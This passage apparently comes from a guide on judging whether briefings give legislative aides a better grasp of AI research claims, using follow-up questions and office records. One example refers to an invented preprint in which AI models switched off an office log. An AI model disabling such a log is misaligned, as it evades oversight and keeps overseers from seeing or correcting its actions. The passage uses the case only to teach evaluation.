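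A year later, someone outside the group can check how many of the claims held up and which ones the group corrected. They could also ask aides in both halves a few factual questions. For the invented preprint about the office log, they could ask how many of the five models switched off the log and what instructions the models had received. If briefed aides are more worried than the others but no better at answering, the briefing has raised concern without improving their understanding of the finding. Few aides answer surveys, so the evaluator should rely on public records for the main outcomes and use the answers as a supplement.

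An office can keep a shorter version of the same record for its own use. Before a meeting, the aide writes down the member's current position on the bill and the strongest reason for it. Afterwards, the aide notes any change and the claim that led to it. If that claim later turns out to be wrong, the office will know which position to reconsider.
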